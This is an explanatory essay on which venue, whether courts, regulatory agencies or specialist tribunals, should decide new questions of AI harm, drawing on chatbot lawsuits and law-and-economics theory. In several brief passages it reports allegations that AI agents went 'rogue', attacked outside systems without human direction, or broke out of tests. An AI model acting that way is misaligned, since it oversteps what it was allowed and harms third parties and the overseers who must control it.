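# Courts, agencies or specialist tribunals: who should settle new questions about AI harm

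## The question, the three venues and how a decision becomes a rule

When an artificial intelligence system harms someone in a way the law has not yet addressed, somebody has to decide who is responsible. In most legal systems, the decision can fall to an ordinary court, a regulatory agency, or a specialist tribunal that hears disputes on only one subject. The choice among these three venues affects more people than the injured person and the company, because the decision may become a rule for everyone else. The choice matters most for novel questions, which no binding rule yet answers. At least three such questions were open in the United States in December 2026.

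One new question is whether a chatbot is a product. Under strict liability, which applies in most US states, the seller of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes even if the seller took every reasonable care. The seller of a service usually has to pay only if it was careless. American courts have tended to treat software as a service, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says it is unclear whether they will extend strict liability to the language models behind chatbots. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court filings as a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Google has argued that a chatbot's changing outputs are not a proper subject for product claims, as Mealey's reported in *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). In 2025 a federal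 judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product, but only for claims about the app's design, not the ideas in its output. On 1 December 2026 families suing OpenAI in San Francisco were still learning whether the law can hold the developer responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

Another question is who is legally responsible for what an AI agent does. An agent is a system that carries out a task by itself, using a browser or other software, and it may take steps that nobody chose. The developer trained it, a business may have deployed it, and a user gave it the task. Existing law offers arguments for and against holding each of them responsible. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, mostly over safety claims and children. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the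 complaints also concerned "rogue" agents, and Iowa added a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators want a statute that would make both the makers and the users of advanced models liable for the models' misuse, in civil and criminal law. That suggests the senators do not trust existing law to hold the right people liable.

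The last question is when anyone may block a model before it harms people. Injury law mostly compensates people after they have been harmed. A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, but a judge will normally want evidence of a real threat, and the developer holds most of that evidence for an unreleased model. In November 2026 four advocacy groups asked a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, alleging that AI agents had attacked outside systems without human direction. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) rests on a general statute about business practices. How far such a statute lets a judge control AI development is itself a new question.

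### Who decides, and with what powers

An ordinary court takes disputes of every kind. The judge is a generalist, and in an American injury case a jury of lay people often decides the facts. Anyone with a legal claim can start a case, as can some public officials, such as the attorneys general who sued OpenAI, but the court cannot start one itself. Each side brings its own evidence and pays its own experts, and in the United States each can force the other to hand over internal documents before trial (discovery). The court can order the loser to pay damages and can sometimes grant an injunction. On appeal, a higher court decides points of law afresh (de novo review) but mostly accepts the trial court's findings of fact.

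A regulatory agency is a public body to which the legislature has given some powers over a field, such as medicines or aviation. Its officials make the decisions, usually with help from technical staff. Members of the public can complain or petition, but the agency largely chooses which issues to take up. It can draw on inspections, company reports and research that no party to a lawsuit would have paid for. It acts mainly through rulemaking and agency adjudication. In rulemaking, it writes general rules for the future, usually after publishing a draft and inviting comments. In agency adjudication, it decides a particular case by its own order. Some agencies can also issue a declaratory ruling, which is a formal statement of how existing law applies to a new situation.

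An agency's statute determines what it can order. Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, gives the example of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which coordinates recalls, develops safety standards and studies injuries. Whether a chatbot is a product therefore matters for agencies as well as for lawsuits, although the commission works under its own statutory definition, which a court's ruling on injury law would not settle. Agencies rarely compensate injured people. Courts review agency decisions to check whether the agency stayed within its statute, followed the procedure and gave adequate reasons. The US Supreme Court has recently made that review stricter.

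A specialist tribunal decides individual disputes, as a court does, but only on the subject set by its statute, and its members are chosen for their knowledge of that subject. A panel may include a lawyer and a doctor or engineer. The statute also defines who can bring a claim, such as injured people in a compensation scheme or a company that wants a rival's patent cancelled. Procedure tends to be simpler than in court, with more done in writing and less discovery, and members can draw on their own knowledge to question experts. Many tribunals can do little more than award money on a fixed scale or overturn an official's decision. Appeals go to a higher tribunal or an ordinary court, often only on points of law.

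Real institutions do not match these descriptions exactly. The US Patent Office has a board of specialist judges who rule on whether patents are valid, which makes the board a tribunal inside an agency. In England, most tribunals belong to the court system, and the Upper Tribunal's rulings on law bind the First-tier Tribunal beneath it. An injured person in the European Union sues in a national court, but that court can ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg what EU law means, and the answer guides courts in every member state. EU legislators have also settled by statute much of what American judges are still arguing about. A 2024 directive counts software as a product, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. China's Supreme People's Court can issue general interpretations that lower courts must apply, without waiting for an appeal, which an American lawyer would see as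 more like rulemaking than judging.

The legislature normally picks the venue, and if it does nothing, a claim for compensation usually goes to the ordinary courts. The legislature may choose for reasons other than competence. Law & Liberty's *Competition Between Courts and Agencies* gives an example from 1887, when Congress was creating the first major US regulatory agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission. The Senate backed a bill for enforcement by a commission whose members it would have the power to confirm. Opponents feared that the Senate and the railroads would control the commission, so they backed enforcement through the courts. One episode is weak evidence for the essay's larger claim that politics explains the rise of agencies better than expertise does, but it is still a good reason not to ask only which venue is best suited. Scherer (2016) asked only that in *Regulating Artificial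 Intelligence Systems*, which gave agencies the content of the rules and courts the allocation of responsibility after harm.

### Ending a dispute and making a rule

All three venues can settle a dispute, but doing so does not always make a rule for others. Much of what looks like new law in the early AI cases binds nobody outside the case.

Precedent connects the two. A precedent is a decision that later courts must follow (binding) or may take into account (persuasive). Common law, the law that judges build up case by case, consists of such decisions. But a decision sets a precedent only if it comes from a high enough court. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a tentative ruling, a San Diego Superior Court judge let a claim go ahead that treated the Uber app as a product. The judge also refused a request to take notice of other material, quoting the California principle that "a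 written trial court ruling has no precedential value", which applies equally to the judge's own ruling.

Early rulings also decide less than they appear to. Many come on a motion to dismiss, where the judge assumes that everything the plaintiff alleges is true and decides only whether the plaintiff could then win, as The Dispatch explains. A defendant who loses such a motion in a US federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* notes about the Florida chatbot case. The judge in that case refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026, according to Rinkerman, so no appeal court ruled on whether the app was a product.

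| Decision | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
| Settlement (an agreement to end the claim, often on secret terms) | The parties who sign it |
| Trial verdict that nobody appeals | The parties, though some US courts stop a losing defendant from fighting the same point again against a new plaintiff |
| Published appellate decision | Lower courts in that court's territory; courts elsewhere may take it into account |
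| Agency order in one case | The company it names; the agency should give reasons if it later changes course |
| Declaratory ruling | Those before the agency, with guidance for others in the same position |
| Regulation | Everyone it covers |
| Specialist tribunal's ruling | The parties; later panels often follow it |
| Ruling of the appeal body above a tribunal | Usually the panels below it |

The "Territory" restriction in the second column matters in the United States because injury law belongs mainly to the states. The product question can therefore have fifty answers, and a federal court's reading of a state's law does not bind that state's judges. National Law Review expects the answer to vary by jurisdiction for years. Bernard and Hendrix counted nine state courts about to consider many of the same claims against OpenAI in parallel.

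Non-binding decisions can still change behaviour, because lawyers cite them and companies' insurers read them. *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (2024) goes further and treats AI lawsuits as a form of regulation already in operation, since they determine who can seek redress and which injuries count. That seems right as a description of their influence, but a company cannot learn what it must do next year from another company's confidential settlement.

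### One injury in three venues

In an invented case, Ruth Dolan is on warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks a chatbot whether she can add ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot's answer is yes. The combination raises the risk of bleeding. Dolan bleeds internally and spends two weeks in hospital. The developer had tested the model on medical questions, but not on this pair of drugs.

Dolan sues in a state trial court, claiming that the chatbot is a defective product. The developer replies that it provides a service. The judge provisionally assumes that her account is true and lets the claim proceed, and each side hires a doctor and an engineer. If the developer then pays her on condition that she keeps the terms private, the next patient learns nothing from the case. If a jury finds for her and the developer pays, the next patient may read about it, but the next judge can still hold that a chatbot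 is a service. A ruling that it is a product binds trial courts across the state only if somebody appeals and the appeal court publishes an opinion saying so. If Dolan wins at trial, that depends on the developer choosing to appeal rather than pay.

Now suppose the legislature has put consumer chatbots under an agency, and Dolan sends it a complaint. The agency may do nothing, or wait for more complaints. It may bring a case against this one developer and order changes to the model. It may issue a declaratory ruling that its existing rules on drug information cover chatbots. Or it may propose a regulation requiring every chatbot to ask about other medicines before it answers a question about doses. It would then take comments from developers and pharmacists and publish a final text with reasons. The regulation would bind all chatbot developers, including those Dolan never complained about.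 She would get no money from it, but a later patient could use a breach of it in court as evidence of carelessness.

In the third version, Dolan takes her claim to an AI injury tribunal. She fills in a form and attaches the chat log and her hospital records. A panel of a lawyer, a pharmacologist and a software engineer decides that a chatbot is defective if it answers such a question without asking about other medicines, and awards her a sum from a fixed scale. Later panels do not have to agree, but if the next eleven do, developers will treat the ruling as a rule whatever its formal status. If the panels disagree, there is no rule until the appeal body chooses between their decisions.

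### Five yardsticks

Dolan would probably judge the venues by whether she got paid. For the rule that comes out of her case, five other measures matter.

Lag is the time from the first harm to a decision that binds people other than the parties. A quick payment to Dolan does not shorten it. A regulation already in force when she typed her question would have no lag, but its drafters would have had to guess what the harm would be.

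Consistency is whether similar cases get similar answers, so that a second patient with the same drugs and the same chatbot would get the same result as Dolan before another jury or in another state. Expertise is whether the people deciding understand the technical evidence well enough to notice when an expert is wrong. In Dolan's case, that requires some knowledge of pharmacology and of how developers test models. Legal power covers what the venue may order, against whom, and whether the order will be upheld on review. Ease of revision is how much time and effort it takes to change a rule once the technology has changed.

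Improving one of these can worsen another. A venue can cut the lag by ruling broadly in the first case it sees, but that case may be unusual, and *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* lists overgeneralising from particular facts among the main dangers of making AI law through lawsuits. Greater legal power generally brings slower procedure, because a company that stands to lose a model will demand a full hearing and then an appeal. Ease of revision can also reduce consistency. A tribunal panel that can drop last month's ruling adapts quickly, but two patients with identical injuries may get different results.

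The form of the law matters as well as the venue. A rule, such as "ask about other medicines before answering a question about doses", fixes in advance what is allowed. A standard, such as "take reasonable care", gets its meaning case by case. The rule is easier to apply evenly, but it may make little sense once chatbots can read a patient's prescriptions. The standard would not need amending then, but developers have to guess what it requires until enough cases have been decided.

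How much each yardstick matters also depends on the question. Deciding whether a chatbot is a product can wait some years for a good answer, because compensation can repair at least part of the harm done in the meantime. But an order to hold back a dangerous model is of little use after the model is released.

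## The case for ordinary courts

Ruth Dolan could go to an ordinary court from the start, whereas a legislature had to create the agency and the tribunal in the other versions of her case. Supporters of the courts argue that general law already covers most new harms, and that judges do better than people who draft statutes because judges rule on events that have happened. They add that many courts can try different answers to the same question, and that the better answers tend to last.

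### Old law and new harms

Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), argues that the law needs very little change to deal with AI. Most injury law does not mention any technology. A person who carelessly causes foreseeable harm must pay for it, whether the harm came through a horse, a car or a chatbot. The law on fraud and broken contracts works in much the same way. Dickinson calls this general-purpose law and thinks that changes to it in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general". A judge can ask whether the developer in Dolan's case took reasonable care without a statute on chatbots.

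Dickinson also distrusts legislation about new technology. Lawmakers have gone through the same cycle of wonder, fear and legislation with the printing press, comic books, video games and now ChatGPT, and large companies usually have the most influence over the resulting rules. Small companies may not be able to afford to comply. After Mississippi passed a law in 2024 requiring social media platforms to verify their users' ages, Bluesky, a small rival of the big platforms, stopped operating in the state. Dickinson's argument also draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no central authority can gather the local, changing knowledge that good decisions need. Legislators writing a rule about AI have to guess where the technology is going, whereas a judge only has to find out what happened to the plaintiff.

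The history is selective, though. Most of the harm feared from comic books and video games never came. Medicines and aircraft would be a harder test, because they caused real harm and legislatures did not leave it to lawsuits.

General law also has gaps. Programmers who sued GitHub over its AI coding assistant lost their privacy claims in 2023 because they had not identified any particular sensitive information at risk. *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* uses the case to illustrate how judges readily recognise injuries that a person can see or feel but often dismiss claims about lost privacy. The argument for general law is therefore strongest for deaths and physical injuries, which are also the subject of most of the chatbot suits by families.

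Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court, gave courts a more modest role in *A Common Law for the Age of AI* (2019). In a passage that *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* quotes, he observes that common law ideas shape how the public discusses everyday dealings and how agencies analyse the problems they are supposed to reduce. On this view, an agency that later writes a rule for chatbots will borrow its notion of a defect, or of reasonable care, from judges. The Columbia essay builds on this, treating lawsuits and public regulation as complements and pointing out that a lawsuit may be the only practical option while a legislature is deadlocked.

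### Why bad rules might not last

None of this shows that judges will choose good rules. But two economic theories suggest that judges need not be especially wise, because litigation itself helps produce good rules.

In 1977, George Priest and Paul Rubin separately published versions of a theory about inefficient legal rules, meaning rules that cost society as a whole more than some other rule would. As Gennaioli and Shleifer (2006) summarise it in *The Evolution of Common Law*, people are more likely to go to court instead of settling when a rule is inefficient, so judges get more chances to replace it.

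Suppose, for example, that a court makes developers liable for a harm that users could avoid more cheaply. The rule costs developers $10 million a year and saves users $4 million, so developers would gain $10 million a year by getting it overturned. Under the opposite rule, users would gain only $4 million a year by getting it overturned. The side that loses under the worse rule therefore has more to gain from challenging it, and will probably do so more often.

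Suppose judges do no better than a coin toss, so half of all challenges succeed. In any year, somebody challenges the bad rule with probability 0.4 and the good rule with probability 0.1. The chance that a court replaces the bad rule with the good one is then 0.2 a year, and the chance of the reverse is 0.05. In the long run, the good rule is in force for 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05), or 80 per cent, of the time.

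This argument depends on people challenging the bad rule more often than the good one. If they challenged both equally often, the good rule would be in force only half the time. Gennaioli and Shleifer list several scholars who doubt that this difference is reliable. Hadfield (1992) argued that the less efficient precedents are not necessarily the ones people challenge. Hathaway (2001) pointed out that the duty to follow precedent ties later law to whichever case happened to come first. Zywicki (2003) thought that the common law improved in this way in the nineteenth century but no longer does, because judges follow their own preferences and litigants push for rules that favour them.

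AI injuries give a further reason for doubt, because a developer expects to face the same question many times and will spend money to win a favourable precedent, while a family sues only once. If a bad rule favours developers, it may harm thousands of users, none of whom loses enough to justify paying for an appeal. Law firms that regularly bring such cases partly offset this imbalance, since they have their own stake in later cases.

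### How judges refine a rule

Gennaioli and Shleifer describe a different mechanism, in which the law improves because judges make it depend on more facts. A judge who dislikes a precedent seldom overrules it. More often, the judge distinguishes the earlier case by accepting its rule but holding that the outcome also depends on a fact the earlier judge did not consider.

Gennaioli and Shleifer use the example of a dog that bites someone while off the leash. They score each case from 0 to 1 on the dog's aggressiveness (*a*), from a golden retriever to a pit bull, and on how crowded the place is (*d*), from an empty forest to a playground. They assume all combinations are equally likely. In the model, a leash is worth the trouble exactly when *a* + *d* is at least 1, so the owner should pay in those cases and no others.

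The first appeal concerns only the dog's temper, so the judge can only set a cut-off, *A*, on *a*. Under this rule, an owner wrongly pays in (1 − *A*)²/2 of cases and wrongly avoids paying in *A*²/2. If *A* is 1/2, each share is an eighth, so the rule is wrong in a quarter of all cases.

Later, someone appeals a case about a gentle dog on a playground. The new judge must keep the cut-off of 1/2 but can also consider the location. The owner of a gentle dog now pays if the place is very crowded (*d* of at least 3/4), and the owner of an aggressive dog does not pay if the place is nearly empty (*d* below 1/4). If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, these cut-offs are the best available and halve the share of wrong answers.

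| When the owner pays | Pays wrongly | Escapes wrongly | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive dogs only (*a* ≥ 1/2) | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Aggressive dogs if *d* ≥ 1/4, gentle dogs if *d* ≥ 3/4 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| Always | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Practically never | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Crowded places only (*d* ≥ 1/2) | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The last three rows show how judges' bias can affect the law's accuracy. Suppose the first judge favors victims and makes every owner pay. A second judge who favors owners can distinguish so many cases from that precedent that almost no owner pays, which leaves the law as inaccurate as before. A more moderate second judge would also distinguish some cases, but would halve the errors by doing so.

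In the model, every judge has some bias, and changing the law takes effort, so only judges who strongly dislike a rule change it. Gennaioli and Shleifer find that change still helps on average, because opposite biases tend to cancel out while the new fact stays in the law. They call this the Cardozo Theorem, after the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in 1921 that the eccentricities of judges "balance one another".

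They do not claim that the law becomes fully efficient, and they call the conditions for that "implausibly strict". Overruling brings no such improvement in their framework. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer later looked for convergence on a single rule in actual American cases and did not find it. The dogs in the model also stay the same from one appeal to the next. A chatbot may go through several versions between appeals, so the fact a judge has added to the legal rule may no longer be the one that matters.

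This theory is also in some tension with Dickinson's. Dickinson values stable law, but in Gennaioli and Shleifer's model the law improves only because judges who dislike it keep changing it. The two are compatible if the general duty to take reasonable care stays fixed while judges change what it requires.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known American chatbot case shows how far existing law can stretch, but also that a case may set little precedent. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. The company ran Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14, after months of heavy use, and Garcia blamed the app's design. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had rehired them and agreed a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's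 technology.

Garcia was able to sue without an AI statute. Her claims included product liability, negligence, failure to warn, unjust enrichment and violation of Florida's law against deceptive trade practices. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let nearly all the claims proceed. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and, at Garcia's request, removed Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the case.

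Conway had little guidance on the product question. Florida's Supreme Court had adopted a standard statement of strict liability that does not define "product" and gives only tangible examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts elsewhere had generally refused to treat ideas as products, even when a plaintiff alleged that a video game had inspired a stabbing. But in 2022 a Florida trial judge had treated the Lyft app as a product in a case where the plaintiff said the app had distracted a driver. That claim concerned the app itself, not any idea in it.

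Conway drew the same line in her order, holding that Character.AI is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not so far as they arise from ideas or expression within it. Garcia's complaints about the design included the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to report problems or exclude indecent content. She also complained about what the characters said about sex and suicide. Conway reasoned that even if those conversations did the harm, the design defects had made them possible.

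This is distinguishing much as Gennaioli and Shleifer describe it. Conway kept the old rule that ideas are not products and made the answer depend on a second fact, whether the claim is about design or content. The decisions she cited were weak authority, however. The Lyft ruling came from a trial court, and the one about the dating app Grindr was only a recommendation, which no judge had adopted before the parties ended the case.

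In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman thinks the line is illusory, because nobody can describe a defect in an app without describing what the app does. Goldman also sees design choices as part of the developer's own expression. The objection is stronger against the complaint about human mannerisms, which consist largely of words, than against the complaint about age checks.

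The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole suit. Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that a chatbot's output is speech. The defendants compared the chatbot with video games and social media, but in her view they did not explain why words that a language model strings together express anything.

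Some reports overstated the judge's ruling. Mealey's *Judge: Product Suit Over Character.AI Proceeds, Speech Protections Don't Apply* (2025) reported that Conway had found the outputs "are not protected speech". She had made no such finding, and according to Legal Newsline, a company spokesperson stressed that she was not yet ready to rule on all the company's arguments. FIRE, a free-speech group that sided with the company, called her analysis of the issue "cursory".

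Conway ruled before anyone had proved that the app was defective or that a defect caused Sewell's death. Garcia alleged that Google knew of the danger because its own employees had raised concerns about an earlier model. Goldman notes that Google may since have dealt with those concerns, but that a judge cannot consider such evidence on a motion to dismiss. Conway also gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on whether a Florida court had power over the founders. The claim that judges decide on real facts is true of trials and of appeals from them, but not of Conway's order.

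The parties settled in January 2026, before any trial, and the case was dismissed that October. By then the company was in bankruptcy.

### The suits that followed

Other plaintiffs sued before *Garcia* ended. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) describes a mother's suit blaming the design of OpenAI's chatbot for her daughter's death. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents families, announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

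A case later that month resembles Dolan's. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. They call this practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Medical licensing rules are much older than chatbots, and whether they apply to chatbots is the sort of question Dickinson would leave to a judge.

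State governments have also sued under laws that predate the technology. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection statutes, accusing it of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) lists Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia as having filed separately in their own state courts on the same day, with Iowa the eighth. The Arizona Attorney General's Office announced its suit in *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*.

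California followed with a lawsuit in November. Its attorney general also alleges deceptive safety claims, and adds that OpenAI is a public nuisance for developing models that could put the public at risk, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old doctrine about conduct, such as blocking a highway, that interferes with rights everyone shares. It matters here because a judge who finds a nuisance can order the defendant to end it, as well as to pay.

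These state suits put the argument for many courts into practice, since judges in other states need not follow one judge's bad answer. The families' suits offer less variety because many are in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* warned in 2024 that AI suits were collecting in a few places, before a few judges and with similar kinds of plaintiff. The state suits partly offset that concentration. None of the suits against OpenAI appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026.

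### What happens when cases settle

This litigation may produce no binding law if the defendants settle. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has made a version of this objection. Priest's and Rubin's mechanism depends on rulings, and a settlement ends the case that would have produced one.

Settlement also skews which cases reach a judge. A developer facing many claims has reason to settle the strongest and fight the rest, so any precedent that emerges will favour developers. In the example with the coin-tossing judges, suppose developers benefit from the bad rule and settle three quarters of the challenges to it. Challenges to the bad rule then reach a judge at a rate of 0.1 instead of 0.4, and the good rule is in force for 50 per cent of the time instead of 80.

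Social media litigation shows the problem on a larger scale. Courts with many similar claims often try a few test cases first to see how juries react. The second such trial in Los Angeles over harm to children was due in November 2026. Meta settled beforehand, as CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial* (2026) reports. Snap then settled with two plaintiffs during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*, so no jury heard the case.

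Defenders of the courts can reply that a lawsuit changes conduct long before an appeal court rules. Goldman, who thinks Conway was wrong, predicted that plaintiffs' lawyers would take her order as encouragement to sue. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, credits Garcia's suit with starting a wave of lawsuits.

Lawsuits also make information public. When Garcia (2025) testified to the US Senate in September 2025, she drew on filings in her case, including the defendant's motion to dismiss. Legislators could therefore read the defendant's legal position without holding an investigation. In its suit against Character Technologies, Kentucky used the company's records to count more than 21.6 million US accounts.

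Litigation can also be costly. Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, which lets it keep operating while a court supervises its debts and sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports more than $50 million of debt and emphasises the cost of development. The founders and dozens of other staff had also left two years earlier.

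Bankruptcy also limits compensation through the courts. Anyone with an unpaid claim against Character.AI now has to compete with its other creditors. One source of money is Disney, which has agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). A group of state attorneys general has told the bankruptcy court that any sale must deal with child safety, age checks and users' data. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes their filing as a notice that reserves the right to object, so the court has not yet had to rule on those demands.

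A settlement can include new safeguards as well as money. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to end a trial over teenage social media addiction and resolve claims by nearly every state. It also promised stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. Fortune notes that those measures did not apply to the rest of the industry, although Meta soon urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. The same month, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. The lawsuits may have encouraged this, but the timing alone does not prove it. The watchdog group Common Sense Media later found that some of the protections did not work as intended.

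So the reply is persuasive about conduct but not about law. A company that has not settled may copy Meta's safeguards or ignore them.

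## The case for regulatory agencies

If an agency made Meta's safeguards compulsory, every platform under its authority would have to adopt them, rather than each company deciding for itself. Supporters also value agencies because, unlike courts, they can act before anyone is hurt and open an investigation without waiting for somebody to bring a case.

### Landis and his successors

James Landis gave the classic statement of this view in *The Administrative Process* (1938). He had helped design and then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. Landis argued that courts and legislatures could not govern an industrial economy alone, because judges see an industry only through the disputes that litigants bring and legislators soon have to move on to other business. In a passage that Scherer quotes, he wrote that regulating an industry well took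 people who would devote "fifty-two weeks a year, year after year, to a particular problem". He also wanted the agency to hold powers that the US Constitution divides among separate branches, so that the same body could write rules, investigate and enforce.

Scherer applies the argument to AI. A court must base its decision on the evidence that the parties produce, and jurors may not do their own research. This works well for finding out what happened to one plaintiff but poorly for assessing a technology, because the evidence concentrates on the feature that caused the harm. Ruth Dolan's jury would hear about warfarin and ibuprofen, but probably not about patients whom the same chatbot had warned against a dangerous combination. The selection of cases is also skewed, because lawyers take those that are likely to pay well, which may not be those that would prevent the most harm. An agency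 can study all of a chatbot's users before it decides anything.

Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024) point out in *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* that an agency can act on a risk spread thinly over millions of people, whereas people who sue must show a concrete injury. An agency can also demand records that companies treat as trade secrets, so the government does not have to rely on whistleblowers.

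The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, used this power in September 2025 when it ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The FTC did not have to accuse any of them of breaking the law. Garcia could use her lawsuit to seek records from the companies she sued, but she had little chance of seeing their competitors' records.

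Some writers would go further and require permission before release. Andrew Tutt, in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), proposed a federal agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until their makers had shown they were safe, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, rather than on the person asking a judge for an injunction.

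An agency's power to act early is less useful when nobody knows what the harm will be. Scherer concedes that further research, or even public use, may be the only way to find out which AI systems are harmful. A rule for AI agents that break out of a test and attack a stranger's computers would have taken more foresight than a rule about drug interactions, which would have needed little because pharmacists check for them every day. Rulemaking can also be so slow that the harm happens before the rule is in place.

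### Shavell's four factors

The economist Steven Shavell made the argument more precise in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), where he asked whether liability or regulation does more to keep down the combined cost of accidents, precautions and administration.

Under liability, a company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will keep adding precautions until another dollar spent on them would save less than a dollar of harm. Nobody in government has to know what the right precaution is. A regulator does have to know, because it tells companies which precautions to take. Shavell compared liability and regulation on four factors.

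The first factor is who knows more about the risk. A company usually knows its own activity better than an official does, and an official who knows less will demand too much of some companies and too little of others. This normally favours liability, although a regulator may know more when understanding the risk requires expensive research.

Regulation also has an advantage when a company might be unable to pay for the harm it causes or might escape being sued for it. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to worry about harm beyond that amount. It also has less reason to prevent harm if victims are unlikely to sue, which may be the case when the harm is thinly spread, takes years to appear or is hard to trace to one company.

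Administrative cost, the last factor, usually favours liability. Lawsuits are expensive, but they arise only after harm, and most settle. Regulation continually imposes costs on every company, including those that would never have hurt anyone.

Suppose that a developer with assets of $1 billion is about to release an agent whose expected harm is $10 billion, and that the chance of a successful suit is 50 per cent. Even if the harm is certain to happen, the developer can lose only its $1 billion, and will lose it only half the time. Its expected payment is therefore at most

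0.5 × $1 billion = $0.5 billion,

which is 5 per cent of the expected harm. The figure is lower still if the harm is unlikely but enormous. If the $10 billion represents a 10 per cent chance of a $100 billion disaster, the expected payment falls to 0.1 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $50 million.

Suppose extra testing would cost $0.8 billion and prevent all of the harm. Society would gain $9.2 billion, but the developer would save at most $0.5 billion in damages. Testing would leave the developer at least $0.3 billion worse off, so it would have no financial reason to do it.

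If a developer that causes $10 billion of harm has only a 50% chance of being sued, a court could double the damages to $20 billion so that the expected payment equals the harm. This works only if the developer has at least $20 billion, since one with $1 billion would still pay only $1 billion. Compulsory insurance could cover the gap for smaller developers if an insurer were willing to sell it, or an agency could require developers to test their systems.

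How far this applies depends on the developer and the harm. Meta could afford its social media settlement, while Character Technologies went bankrupt. The extent also differs between Dolan's injury and a large break-in by an agent.

| Factor | Dolan's bleeding | An agent that breaks into many outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The developer knows the model, but any pharmacist knows the drugs | The developer knows most, and may still not foresee what the agent will do |
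| Ability to pay | Almost any developer could pay | A small developer could not pay for widespread damage |
| Chance of escaping suit | The chat log identifies the chatbot, but some patients will never connect the advice with the injury | High if victims cannot tell whose agent it was |
| Administrative cost | A few lawsuits, against a rule that every chatbot must follow | Supervision of a small number of advanced developers, against many complicated lawsuits |

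On these factors, liability works fairly well for Dolan, and the case for regulation is much stronger for the agent. But Shavell compared liability with regulation, and choosing between them does not fully settle which institution should decide. A legislature can write a safety rule itself, and a specialist tribunal can award damages. The analysis supports an agency only if someone must write detailed rules in advance and the legislature lacks the time or knowledge to do so. Shavell also expected society to use liability and regulation together for many risks.

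### Rules made one decision at a time

An agency can sometimes make new law without writing a regulation, by interpreting an old statute or bringing cases until a pattern emerges. Sharma and Rozenshtein see this as a way to fill gaps when a harm appears that nobody considered when drafting the existing rules.

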